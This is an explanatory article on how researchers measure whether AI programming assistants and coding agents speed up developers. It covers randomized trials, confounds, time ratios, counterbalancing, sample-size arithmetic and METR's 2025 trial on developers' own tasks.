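# Measuring whether AI programming assistants speed up developers: experiments, models of task duration and their confounds

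## What an experiment on coding speed compares

AI programming assistants use large language models to write, explain and change code. To find out whether they make programmers faster, researchers compare how long tasks take in two conditions: AI-allowed, where developers may use an assistant but need not, and AI-disallowed, where they must work without one. Results have differed widely. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) found that freelancers with access to GitHub Copilot finished a small exercise in less than half the time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use the tools of early 2025. Neither result describes the tools of late 2026, but anyone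 running or judging a new study will face the same measurement problems.

Employers care whether AI assistants speed up developers because the tools are expensive. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports that they can cost a large organisation millions of dollars a year. Economists use the time saved per task to estimate national productivity. If AI speeds up the programmers who build AI, progress in AI may also speed up, which is why METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps trying to measure the effect.

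### Suggestions, chat and agents

The oldest form of assistance is the suggestion in the editor. When the programmer pauses, a grey snippet appears at the cursor, and one keystroke accepts it. This saves typing and looking things up, but the programmer has to read the snippet. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had 21 programmers work with the August 2022 version of Copilot and then label recordings of their own sessions. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the session, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14% and waiting for suggestions took 4.2%. Some programmers accepted suggestions before checking them and later edited 53% of these, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Nobody in the study worked without Copilot, so it doesn't show whether the suggestions saved more time than checking them took.

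With chat, the developer describes a problem in ordinary language and gets an explanation or a block of code, which can replace a long search through documentation. But the developer also spends time writing the request, supplying context the model lacks, and copying the answer into the project by hand.

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands over many steps with little human input. It can take over whole stretches of work, such as installing the right software versions or running the tests and fixing what fails. The developer pays in waiting, in reading changes they didn't write, and in redoing whatever went wrong. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, gave 20 students tasks to do with Copilot and with an agent called OpenHands in spring 2025. Correct solutions took 25.1 minutes of the student's time with Copilot and 12.5 with the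 agent. Add the minutes in which the agent was working by itself, though, and the agent's total comes to 27.9. So the agent either halved the time or saved none, depending on the clock. (The averages also cover different sets of solutions, since students solved 60% of tasks with the agent and 25% with Copilot.)

Agents have improved a lot since then, and developers give them much more work. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote virtually all the code that the developer kept. Still, only 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in the saved project, and users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns. The longest turns ran for almost an hour, which a developer can waste or spend on something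 else.

### The time nobody observes

Suppose a developer fixes a bug in a payment form in 50 minutes with AI. Whether the AI saved her time depends on how long the same fix would have taken her without it, which nobody knows. She can't find out by repeating the task without AI, because she now knows where the bug is.

People seem to be bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. The developers studied by Becker and colleagues believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19%. That is one study of 16 people, so it doesn't give us a correction to apply to other surveys, such as METR (2026), in which 349 technical workers gave a median answer of three times the speed in early 2026. But it does show that developers can be wrong about whether AI sped up or slowed down work they have just done.

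A language model can also estimate how long work would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applied this method to 5,305 transcripts from seven of the organisation's own staff, using a model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of work. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff actually spent gave factors from about 1.5 to 13. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones, an error larger than many of the effects a study would try to detect. They also tended to be too high, and METR treats the results as a soft upper bound. Epoch AI, a research group, also could not observe what would have happened without AI when it studied the output of OpenAI's agent Codex, so it called its results suggestive and short of causal evidence.

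### Why users and non-users make a bad comparison

The remaining option is to compare the times of developers who use AI with those of developers who don't. But the two groups also differ in other ways, most obviously in skill. A confound is anything other than the AI tool that differs between the compared tasks or people and also affects time.

Suppose a company has 100 fast developers, who need 60 minutes for a standard task, and 100 slow ones, who need 120. Its AI tool adds 10% to the time of anyone who uses it. The fast developers like new tools, so 80 of them adopt it, compared with 20 of the slow ones.

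| | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Chose AI | Chose no AI | Coin: AI allowed | Coin: AI disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast developers | 60 | 66 | 80 people | 20 people | 50 people | 50 people |
| Slow developers | 120 | 132 | 20 people | 80 people | 50 people | 50 people |
| Average time in the group | | | 79.2 min | 108 min | 99 min | 90 min |

The tool adds 10% to everyone's time, but it appears to save 27% because users average 79.2 minutes and non-users 108. Suppose instead that a coin flip determines who may use AI, and that everyone allowed to use it does. Each group then has about 50 fast and 50 slow developers, and the averages are 99 minutes with AI and 90 without, which correctly shows the 10% increase.

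The pattern of adoption in this example is realistic. When Microsoft offered its engineers Copilot CLI, an agent that runs in a command window, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that those who had been creating two or more pull requests (code changes proposed for review) a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had created none. Senior engineers had about 22% higher odds than mid-level ones, and juniors had 13 to 14% lower odds. So when *Evolving with AI* (2026) reports that the number of characters typed grew by 587 a month for AI users and 75 for non-users, the logs alone can't show whether the gap comes from the tool or from the kind of person who adopts it.

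A partial remedy is to compare each developer's weeks with the tool to their own weeks without it, which removes stable differences such as skill. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also did this, but they concede that developers may have had lighter tasks in the weeks when they used the tool heavily.

Researchers can also measure confounds and adjust for them, but only the ones they think of. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 27 studies that explicitly examined how coding assistants affect productivity. Together the studies discussed 44 different confounding variables, but the median study discussed only one.

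Random assignment balances confounders without researchers having to list them. If a coin flip decides whether AI is allowed on a task, then skill, mood, sleep and everything else nobody thought to record will be equal, on average, between the two groups of tasks. Researchers still can't observe how long a particular developer would have taken on the same task under the other condition. But the average time for the AI-disallowed tasks estimates what the AI-allowed tasks would have averaged without AI.

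Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so the groups in a small study can still differ by chance. Suppose the invented company tests only ten developers, five fast and five slow, and picks five at random to use AI. About one draw in ten puts four or five of the fast developers in the AI group. With four, the averages are again 79.2 and 108, which gives the same false saving as before, this time by chance. Such imbalances are rarer with more participants, and researchers can partly correct for them if they measure skill or task difficulty before the draw.

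An experiment can also randomize tasks instead of people, as Becker and colleagues did. The developers then have to list their tasks before the random assignment, because AI changes what people choose to work on. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day. With AI, the engineer writes pull requests twice as fast, so the same work takes six hours. But the engineer may use the spare time to write four more pull requests, and the new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI. The gain in speed is 33% on the old list of tasks and 50% on the new one.

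### Ratios, percentages and rates

The time ratio, r, is the average task time with AI allowed divided by the average task time without. The share of time saved is 1 − r, and the rate of work, in tasks per hour relative to working without AI, is 1/r.

| | Time ratio | Change in time | Rate of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round example | 0.80 | 20% less | 1.25 times |
| Peng and colleagues, tools of 2022 | 0.442 | 55.8% less | 2.26 times |
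| METR survey, median self-report, 2026 | 0.33 | 67% less | 3 times |
| Becker and colleagues, tools of early 2025 | 1.19 | 19% more | 0.84 times |

A developer who needs 20% less time per task completes 25% more tasks per hour, because a 60-minute task now takes 48 minutes and 60/48 is 1.25. The two percentages are close for small effects but differ greatly for large ones, since the time saved can't exceed 100% but the increase in tasks per hour has no upper limit.

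People often confuse a reduction in time with an increase in speed. Peng and colleagues measured average times of 71.17 minutes with the assistant and 160.89 minutes without it, a 55.8% reduction, but called this a "55.8% increase in productivity". Measured in tasks per hour, the increase is 126%. Becker and colleagues report the percentage change in time, r − 1, as a "speedup" or "slowdown", but acknowledge in a footnote that those words properly refer to rates. Because "40% faster" could describe a change in either time or rate, readers need the two times to interpret it.

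Averaging speeds across tasks can make AI seem to save time when it adds time. Suppose two tasks each take an hour without AI, and with AI one takes half an hour and the other takes two hours. The developer works at 2 and 0.5 times the original speed, which averages 1.25, so AI seems to make the developer 25% faster. But the total time rises by 25%, from two hours to two and a half. Averaging the times before converting them to a speed avoids this error.

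### How sure the number is

Any trial includes a limited number of people and tasks, and a different sample would have given a different result. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for this. Peng and colleagues give a 95% interval of 21% to 89% for their 55.8% time saving. If they repeated the experiment many times with new freelancers and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. Their interval is very wide, since its ends correspond to working about 1.3 times and about 9 times as fast with the assistant as without it.

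A tool may still have an effect when the interval around its estimated effect includes zero. In a second trial, begun in August 2025, METR estimated that ten developers from its earlier study took 18% less time with AI allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Those data are consistent with either a large saving or a small loss. For 47 new recruits, METR estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. That result makes a large average saving among the tasks in the data harder to believe.

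The interval also accounts only for chance variation. METR thinks that the developers who expected the most from AI often declined to take part, and that the true time saving is probably larger than these estimates. A larger sample of the same willing developers would narrow the interval but would not correct the bias caused by those who declined.

### What a study has to decide

The decisions come roughly in this order, and the early ones are hard to repair later.

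1. Which developers, and which tasks? Everyone can do the same set exercise, which makes times easy to compare, or developers can bring their own work, which makes the result easier to apply.
2. Does the coin assign developers or tasks? METR notes that assigning whole developers reduces the temptation to hold back tasks they would hate to do by hand. It also puts more people off joining, and it detects effects less well.
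3. What may people use in each condition? Becker and colleagues banned autocomplete based on language models from the AI-disallowed tasks but left search engines alone, although some of those run on AI too.
4. When does the clock start and stop, and does it run while an agent works and the developer is busy elsewhere?
5. What happens to unfinished tasks and to people who leave? Peng and colleagues assigned 45 developers to Copilot and 50 to the control group, and 35 in each group finished. Their averages cover only the finishers.
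6. Which statistical model will turn the times into a time ratio and an interval? Researchers should choose it before they see the results, or they may end up choosing the result.
7. What will the study claim? A time ratio describes the tasks, people and tools that went into it, and a claim about a company's output needs further evidence.

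## Set exercises: comparing two groups, or each developer with themselves

A set exercise is a programming task that researchers prepare in advance and give to every participant. If one developer then takes 40 minutes and another takes 80, the difference isn't due to one having a bigger task. In a between-subject design, each developer works with AI either allowed or disallowed, and researchers compare the two groups. In a within-subject design, each developer works under both conditions, on a different exercise each time, and researchers compare each developer's times across the conditions. The between-subject design is simpler but needs many more participants. In a within-subject design, what developers learn from one exercise can change their time on the next.

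### A toy web server

Peng and colleagues compared two groups of freelancers in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available. They recruited through Upwork, an online marketplace. Most participants were 25 to 34 years old and came from India or Pakistan, and they had coded for six years on average.

The exercise was to write an HTTP server, a program that answers a browser's request for a web page. The program did not use a network. It only had to read the text of a request and return the text of a response, with the right error code if the file was missing or the request made no sense. Participants started from a skeleton and could read, but not change, the twelve automatic tests that their code had to pass. The clock started when they got their copy of the files and stopped when all twelve tests passed. The Copilot group watched a one-minute video about the tool,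 and the control group could search the web as usual.

Part of the gap between the average times, 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, comes from the only four participants who took more than 300 minutes, all of them in the control group. Peng and colleagues write that their results are robust to dropping these four, but dropping them must still reduce the estimated saving. The 35 control participants who finished took 5,631 minutes in total, and these four took at least 1,200 of those. The other 31 therefore averaged at most 143 minutes, which lowers the saving from the published 55.8% to 50% or less.

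The pay scheme may have contributed to those long times. Freelancers earned $160 if they finished within half an hour, less for each further half hour, and $20 if they took more than 150 minutes. After 150 minutes, taking a break no longer reduced their pay, but it still counted toward their measured time.

Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. Five people in the Copilot group started without the tool because they hadn't finished signing up, which probably made the saving look smaller. A more basic limit is that the trial used only one exercise. The interval of 21% to 89% is wide, but it doesn't account for how the saving might vary between exercises. Copilot might cut the time by 56% on a toy server and not at all on a payroll system, and adding participants to a trial with one exercise wouldn't reveal the difference.

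The trial did have an advantage that is hard to reproduce now. It ran before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the control group had few other AI assistants to use.

### A harder exercise at Google

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave professionals a task closer to their daily work. In June and July 2024, 96 Google engineers received ten files with 474 lines of code and had to add a service that logs messages from an invented product. The task involved navigating unfamiliar code, editing several files, and building and testing the result. Half the engineers could use three AI features of Google's own editor: code completion, a paste function that adapts code to its new surroundings, and a box for requesting changes in plain language. The other half switched these features off. Everyone had received training on the features before the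 random assignment, so the training couldn't cause a difference between the groups.

Of the 96 engineers, 93 finished. The 47 with AI averaged 96 minutes and the 46 without it averaged 114, a time ratio of 0.84. Paradis and colleagues give standard errors of 9.3 and 8.1 minutes (a standard error measures how much an average would vary from one sample to the next). These imply a 95% interval for the difference from about 42 minutes less with AI to 6 minutes more, so the comparison in plain minutes doesn't rule out that the features had no effect.

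The published p-value of .038 comes from comparing the logarithms of the times. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect. Going from 100 minutes to 80 lowers the natural logarithm by 0.22, and so does going from 50 to 40, so comparing log times measures proportional change. It also gives less weight to a few very long times.

Paradis and colleagues almost certainly swapped the mean log times of their two groups. They print 4.6 for the AI group and 4.3 for the group without AI, which correspond to 99 and 74 minutes, so the AI group would have been about 35% slower. But they write that the AI group was significantly faster, and the averages in minutes and all the regression estimates also favour AI. The correlation between having AI and log time is negative too, at −0.21. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of log time, 0.69,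 and dividing by that of the condition, 0.50, gives a difference of −0.29, which is about the same size as the printed gap but has the opposite sign.

A log difference of −0.30 means 26% less time. Paradis and colleagues prefer an estimate of 21%, which adjusts for seniority, daily coding hours and earlier use of AI. The adjusted estimate is lower partly because, by chance, 44% of the engineers in the AI group coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group, and such engineers were generally faster. The interval around the 21% runs from 40% less time to 3% more. By my reading, the same data give a reduction of 16% in minutes, 26% in logs and 21% in adjusted logs, so a reader who sees only one of these figures needs to know which it is.

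Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that Google was testing its own tools on its own staff. Engineers across the company already had access to the features, so some people in the control group may have had to give up a tool they were used to.

### Each developer works both ways

The fastest Google engineer took 4 minutes on an exercise that took the slowest 271. Differences that large between people make a moderate effect of AI hard to detect. Comparing each developer with themselves removes the stable part of those differences.

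Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig (2021), in *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language*, compared each developer with themselves, using an early code generator. Developers typed a request in English, such as "reverse a list", and a plugin listed seven snippets from a neural network and seven from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The researchers wrote 14 Python exercises in seven pairs. In one pair, on web scraping, the first exercise was to pull links and text out of a page, and the second was to extract a table and images from Wikipedia. Each participant received four pairs and had the plugin for one randomly chosen exercise in each.

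The plugin made no detectable difference. Xu and colleagues estimated that it added 16 seconds to exercises that typically took most of an hour, and their standard error implies an interval from about 6 minutes less to 7 minutes more. Their regression also separates variation between participants, whose typical times had a standard deviation of about 25 minutes, from variation between exercises, where it was about 18 minutes. In a trial with two groups, the differences between participants would have added noise to the comparison.

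Only 31 of the 64 eligible applicants completed their assigned exercises and stayed in the sample. Xu and colleagues also dropped eight people who never used the plugin, despite instructions to use it. In a trial with two groups, this would have been a serious error, because it would have removed reluctant people from the AI group but left their counterparts in the control group. Here each exclusion removed a person's exercises from both conditions, so the comparison is still fair, but only for people willing to use the plugin.

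Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, used three of these exercises to test Copilot. Their 24 participants, nearly all students, did one exercise with Copilot and another with Intellisense, an ordinary autocomplete that suggests one word at a time. The exercises they finished within the 20-minute limit took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with Intellisense, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.53).

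Even that small advantage depends on leaving out the failures. Five Copilot sessions and two Intellisense sessions failed, all on the two harder exercises, so dropping them lowers the Copilot average more. Vaithilingam and colleagues print the individual times, and if every session that failed or overran counts as 20 minutes, both averages come to about eleven and a half minutes.

The trial also shows how unequal exercises reduce the advantage of a within-subject design. Without Copilot, the easy exercise took 7 minutes on average and the hard one almost 14. A student who did the easy one with Copilot and the hard one without would seem to have saved a lot of time, mostly because the first exercise was easier. These differences roughly cancel across all 24 students, but they add noise to each student's comparison.

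To compare developers with themselves, researchers need two different but equally hard exercises, because anyone who repeated an exercise would already know the solution. Such pairs are difficult to write. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (Paradis, Murillo and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why Google compared two groups instead. Developing a single exercise took eight pilot sessions, with revisions along the way, until three engineers in a row could finish it in under 90 minutes without help. A second exercise would also have made the study too long, since it already took up to four hours of each engineer's time.

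Piloting can show whether two exercises take equally long by hand, but it's harder to make them equally suitable for AI. A repetitive exercise and a subtle one may both take an hour by hand, while an assistant finishes the repetitive one in a minute and is useless for the subtle one. It is safest to use each exercise equally often with and without the assistant.

### Order and carryover

People usually get faster as they become used to the setting, and slower as they tire. If everyone works without AI first and with AI second, researchers can't separate these changes from the effect of AI. Counterbalancing solves this by varying the order. With two exercises, A and B, either exercise can come first, and so can either condition. This gives four sequences, and researchers randomly assign a quarter of the participants to each. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and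 its Perception* (2026) describes a trial with this scheme.

Suppose that exercise A takes 60 minutes by hand and B takes 80. AI saves 12 minutes on either, and practice saves 10 minutes on whichever exercise comes second. The four groups then have these times:

| | Exercise A first | Exercise B first |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | A with AI: 48 min, then B without: 70 min | B with AI: 68 min, then A without: 50 min |
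| AI second | A without AI: 60 min, then B with: 58 min | B without AI: 80 min, then A with: 38 min |

The four times with AI average 53 minutes and the four without average 65, which gives the correct saving of 12 minutes. Using a single sequence can give a badly wrong estimate. If everyone did A by hand and then B with AI, the saving would look like 2 minutes. If everyone did B by hand and then A with AI, it would look like 42. Varying only the exercises isn't enough either. The two groups in the bottom row together give a saving of 22 minutes, because both use AI second and the estimate includes the effect of practice.

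Fatigue works the same way with the opposite sign. Counterbalancing cancels it, provided that an exercise with AI is as tiring as one without.

That requirement also applies to learning, and it is often not met. Carryover is an effect of the first condition that lasts into the second. Suppose people who do the first exercise by hand learn enough to save 10 minutes on the second, but people who start with AI learn nothing useful. In the top row, the second exercises now take 80 and 60 minutes instead of 70 and 50. The average without AI rises to 70 minutes, the average with AI stays at 53, and the apparent saving grows from 12 minutes to 17. Balancing the order doesn't remove this error, because people no longer learn the same amount in both orders.

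Researchers can guard against this by analysing only each person's first exercise. In the example, that gives 58 minutes with AI and 70 without, which is correct again. But this discards half the data and turns the trial into a comparison of two groups, with far too few people in each. It is better to choose exercises where doing one helps little with the other, or to let people practise with the tool and the setting before the timed exercises.

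### How many developers a trial needs

Suppose a team wants to detect a 20% saving with a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the saving is real. On the log scale, a 20% saving is a difference of 0.223, because ln 0.8 = −0.223. Suppose also that log times have a standard deviation of 0.6. If the typical time is an hour, about two thirds of developers take between 33 and 109 minutes.

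For two separate groups, the standard formula is

number per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6² / 0.223²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about 114 developers per group, or 228 in all.

If each developer works both ways, what matters is how much the difference between a person's two log times varies. Its variance is 2 × 0.6² × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.6² again, and the number needed is

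(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6² / 0.223²

or about 57 developers in all. That is a quarter as many people. Even with no correlation, the trial would need only half as many people as one with two groups, simply because everyone contributes two times instead of one.

| True saving | Two groups: developers in each | Two groups: developers in all | Each works both ways: developers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 510 | 1,020 | 255 |
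| 20% | 114 | 228 | 57 |
| 30% | 45 | 90 | 23 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. The variation that Xu and colleagues measured implies a correlation of about 0.53 between one person's times on different exercises, once the difficulty of the exercises is taken out. If it's left in, the correlation falls to about 0.41, and the 57 developers become 67. (These correlations are for times in seconds, so they only approximate those for log times.)

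Google's trial was small by this standard. With its standard deviation of 0.69, detecting a 20% saving would take about 150 engineers per group, and it had 48. A trial of that size can reliably detect only savings of about a third or more. The unadjusted estimate had to be about 25% or higher to reach significance, and it was 26%. If the true saving was 20%, the trial had roughly a one in three chance of reaching significance, and could do so only by overestimating the saving. Small trials that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect, but this doesn't show that Google's estimate is too high.

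The same arithmetic applies to trials that find no effect. Vaithilingam and colleagues tested 24 students on exercises of very unequal length, so they had little chance of detecting a 20% time saving, and their result is weak evidence against a saving of that size.

### Speed and understanding at Anthropic

A developer can also finish sooner by learning less. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two Trio exercises. Half could use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request. All participants then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

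| | AI allowed | AI disallowed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the exercises | about 2 minutes less | | 0.391 |
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% | 0.010 |

The scores and the two minutes come from Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The trial found a fairly clear difference in understanding but provides little evidence about speed. Shen and Tamkin chose the sample size to detect an effect on the quiz. If log times varied as in the example above, 26 people per group would be enough to detect time savings of about 37%, but not much smaller ones.

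Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second exercise, whereas everyone with AI finished it, so the time limit probably made AI's advantage look smaller than it was. But the AI group had already been faster on a warm-up exercise that nobody could use AI for, at 6.5 minutes compared with 8, so some of the measured advantage may not have come from AI.

A pilot with 20 people had found a significant time saving with AI (p = 0.033). Only 60% of the control group finished, compared with 90% of the AI group. Screen recordings showed that people in the control group were losing time on ordinary Python syntax, such as how to format text, which had nothing to do with Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial, which found no significant saving. The pilot was small, so chance may explain some of the change. But the hints plausibly mattered too, because they gave the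 control group help with syntax that the AI group could already get from the assistant.

The earlier pilots showed that participants in an online trial may use AI even when told not to. In the first, 35% of the group without AI used it, and after stricter warnings about 25% still did. If AI cuts an exercise from 100 minutes to 80, and 35% of the control group use it, the control group averages 93 minutes and the measured saving is 14% instead of 20%. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

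The quiz result also makes the carryover in the earlier example more plausible. People who used AI for the first Trio exercises knew less about Trio afterwards, and would probably have been slower on a later Trio exercise without AI. In a within-subject trial with an unfamiliar library, that slowness would have looked like a benefit of AI.

### Trials with coding agents

The trials described so far all tested suggestions or chat. Set-exercise trials with agents are still rare. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) even describes every study in the literature on AI and productivity as a test of suggestions or chat, but that overlooks at least Chen and colleagues' experiment comparing Copilot with an agent. Two agent trials from the second half of 2026 show how hard such trials are to run.

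In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe within 50 minutes. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines. Balepur and colleagues didn't include a group without AI because they expected participants to use it anyway. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

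Everyone then extended their game with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent started with better code but understood it less well, and their advantage largely disappeared. So time saved on the first exercise doesn't necessarily carry over to later work on the same code. Because the comparison group also had AI, the trial can't provide a ratio of time taken with AI to time taken without it.

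*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) did include work without AI. Four engineers at a German company that programs industrial robots worked on six types of task on two days, eight weeks apart. On the first day they did three types with an agent and three without, and on the second day they swapped. The head of the team wrote two versions of each task, one for each day. For example, one version might give the robot's forward path and ask for the return path, while the other gave the return path and asked for the forward one. This is a practical way to get exercises that differ but are about equally hard.

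Three of the engineers attended both days. Their times total 662 minutes with the agent and 493 without it, a time ratio of 1.34. This probably understates the slowdown, because unfinished tasks count only up to their time limit, and the engineers did not finish 15 of 18 tasks with the agent, compared with 6 of 18 without it.

The result is specific to this setting. Customers' code had to stay on the company's own server, so the agent, Claude Code, ran on GPT-OSS 120B, a freely downloadable model far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. The engineers were new to working in a terminal, and they asked the agent to make even trivial changes, such as adding a comma. In response, it often rewrote large parts of the code and lost parts that had been correct. Between the two days, Fares and Herbold also reconfigured the agent and encouraged the engineers to practise with it. This was sensible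 for the company, but it means that both the agent and its users had changed by the second day, and with only four people, no statistical model can separate the effects of these changes.

### Do short exercises favour AI?

Critics of set exercises argue that they contain the kind of work AI does best. The task is small, the instructions are complete and automatic tests show when the code is right. Exercises also leave out the work of finding out what the customer wants, or why a ten-year-old function behaves as it does, which takes up much of a developer's time in ordinary work.

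The participants' behaviour supports this. In the trial by Balepur and colleagues, 79% of the prompts to the agent just copied the stated requirements. In the trial by Vaithilingam and colleagues, four of the students got almost their whole program from Copilot, with little or no correction. The estimates also fit, since Copilot saved 56% of the time on a toy server, while Google's tools saved about 21% on a longer exercise with existing code. But the people and the tools differed too, and Paradis and colleagues think the difference between freelancers and Google staff is the more likely explanation.

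Short exercises don't always favour AI. Xu and colleagues found no time saving, Shen and Tamkin found no clear one, and the robot engineers were slower with AI. Exercises can even put AI at a disadvantage, because participants may have to use an unfamiliar tool in an unfamiliar editor, and half an hour gives them little chance to make up for the time they spend learning it. The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain for older tools. The objection that exercises favour AI is stronger for the agents of late 2026, which can often complete a small, fully specified exercise alone. A trial would then mostly measure how quickly people paste in the instructions and how carefully they check the result.

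A set exercise makes times comparable because everyone has the same work to do, the tests define when it is finished, and developers working without AI can't choose an easier job instead. Another team can repeat the exercise with newer tools, although a published exercise and its solution may be in the newer models' training data.

Comparable exercises make it more likely that a trial correctly measures the effect of AI on those exercises, but they don't make the exercises representative. Developers also still differ widely, with times at Google ranging from 4 to 271 minutes. To find out how much short exercises favour AI, researchers would have to give the same developers both a set exercise and a piece of their own work, and randomise access to the same AI tool for each. None of these trials did so. Until one does, a team that uses set exercises can at least use several, as Xu and colleagues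 did with 14, and include some with existing code and incomplete instructions. If the time ratio varies widely between exercises, the average will be a poor guide to the effect of AI on other work.

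## Real work: METR's 2025 trial on developers' own tasks

Becker and colleagues measured the 19% slowdown on real work instead of set exercises. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers brought 246 tasks they already wanted to do on their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether AI was allowed.

### Listing the tasks before flipping the coin

Each developer started by listing bugs to fix, features to add and code to reorganise. METR asked for tasks of two hours or less where possible, so developers split up bigger jobs. They forecast how long each task would take them with AI and without it. Only then did METR flip a simulated coin for each task. (It had used a different random scheme for 25 early tasks, and leaving those out hardly changes the result.)

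One task came from stdlib, a JavaScript library. A function that splits text into sentences was treating every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast an hour for the fix without AI and 45 minutes with it. The trial randomly assigned the task to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

Developers did the tasks in any order they liked and usually recorded their screens. They submitted each finished change as a pull request, which another developer on the project typically reviewed. The recorded time includes the work before the review and any corrections after it, but not the wait for a reviewer.

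A coin flip assigned individual tasks, rather than developers, to each condition, so every developer supplied times for both conditions and nobody had to write pairs of equally hard exercises. The tasks differed greatly in size, but the developers' forecasts of how long each would take helped to correct for any imbalance between the conditions. Developers made these forecasts before the coin flip, so the condition couldn't influence them. The forecasts predicted actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6.

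Listing the tasks first also fixes what counts as one unit of work. Counts of pull requests or lines of code can rise without any gain to the project, because a developer with AI may split one change into three pull requests or accept 80 lines where 50 would do. Earlier field studies that used such counts found increases of 14% to 51%, according to Becker and colleagues.

Their own data show how much the choice of outcome can matter. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed. Since they also took 19% longer, that comes to roughly 24% more lines per hour worked. A trial that measured lines per hour would have reported a gain in productivity from the same tasks on which this one found a loss of time. (The 47% could be chance, with a p-value of 0.16.)

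### The developers, their projects and their tools

METR looked for regular contributors to large, popular projects. Of the 51 who expressed interest, it selected about 20, some of whom left early. It also stopped collecting work from three people, two because their projects had paused and one for cheating widely.

The remaining 16 developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 commits, or saved sets of changes, to them. The projects were on average ten years old, with 1.1 million lines of code and strict standards for new contributions. Among the projects were scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell.

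METR paid developers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus per finished task because this might have led them to split tasks or lower their standards.

On AI-allowed tasks, developers could choose their own AI tools. METR gave them Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent. It also gave them a half-hour call in which they practised getting the agent to change a file and undoing its changes. It later emailed tips to developers when recordings showed them missing something obvious. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. They used Cursor's agent on 55% of the AI-allowed tasks and its chat on 48%.

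### The result

Developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, so the imbalance is consistent with random assignment. The estimate of 19% more time comes from a regression that adjusts for the forecasts. The raw averages differ by 34%, partly because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. AI-allowed tasks took longer at nearly every point of the distribution, so a few very slow tasks don't explain the result.

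Becker and colleagues give a 95% interval from 2% to 39% more time. Its lower end is close to zero, and the interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, which is moderate evidence of a slowdown.

The evidence against a large speedup is much stronger. If AI had really cut times by 20%, as the developers believed afterwards, the trial's estimate would be about five standard errors from the truth on the log scale, which practically never happens by chance. If AI had cut times by almost 40%, as experts in economics and machine learning had predicted, the estimate would be more than eight standard errors off.

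METR (2025) considered this difference when deciding how to announce the result. It considered emphasising that developers overestimate the benefit of AI, since that finding was statistically firmer and more likely to hold elsewhere. It led with the slowdown because it trusted the measurement and felt that the other framing would underplay a real effect. I think that was defensible, but the safest conclusion is the weaker claim that AI did not save these developers much time.

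The interval describes these 16 people better than it describes experienced developers in general. An alternative calculation, which allows for different developers having taken part, gives a somewhat wider interval. The work was also unevenly divided, with one developer completing 28 tasks, another completing two, and five together completing 112 of the 246.

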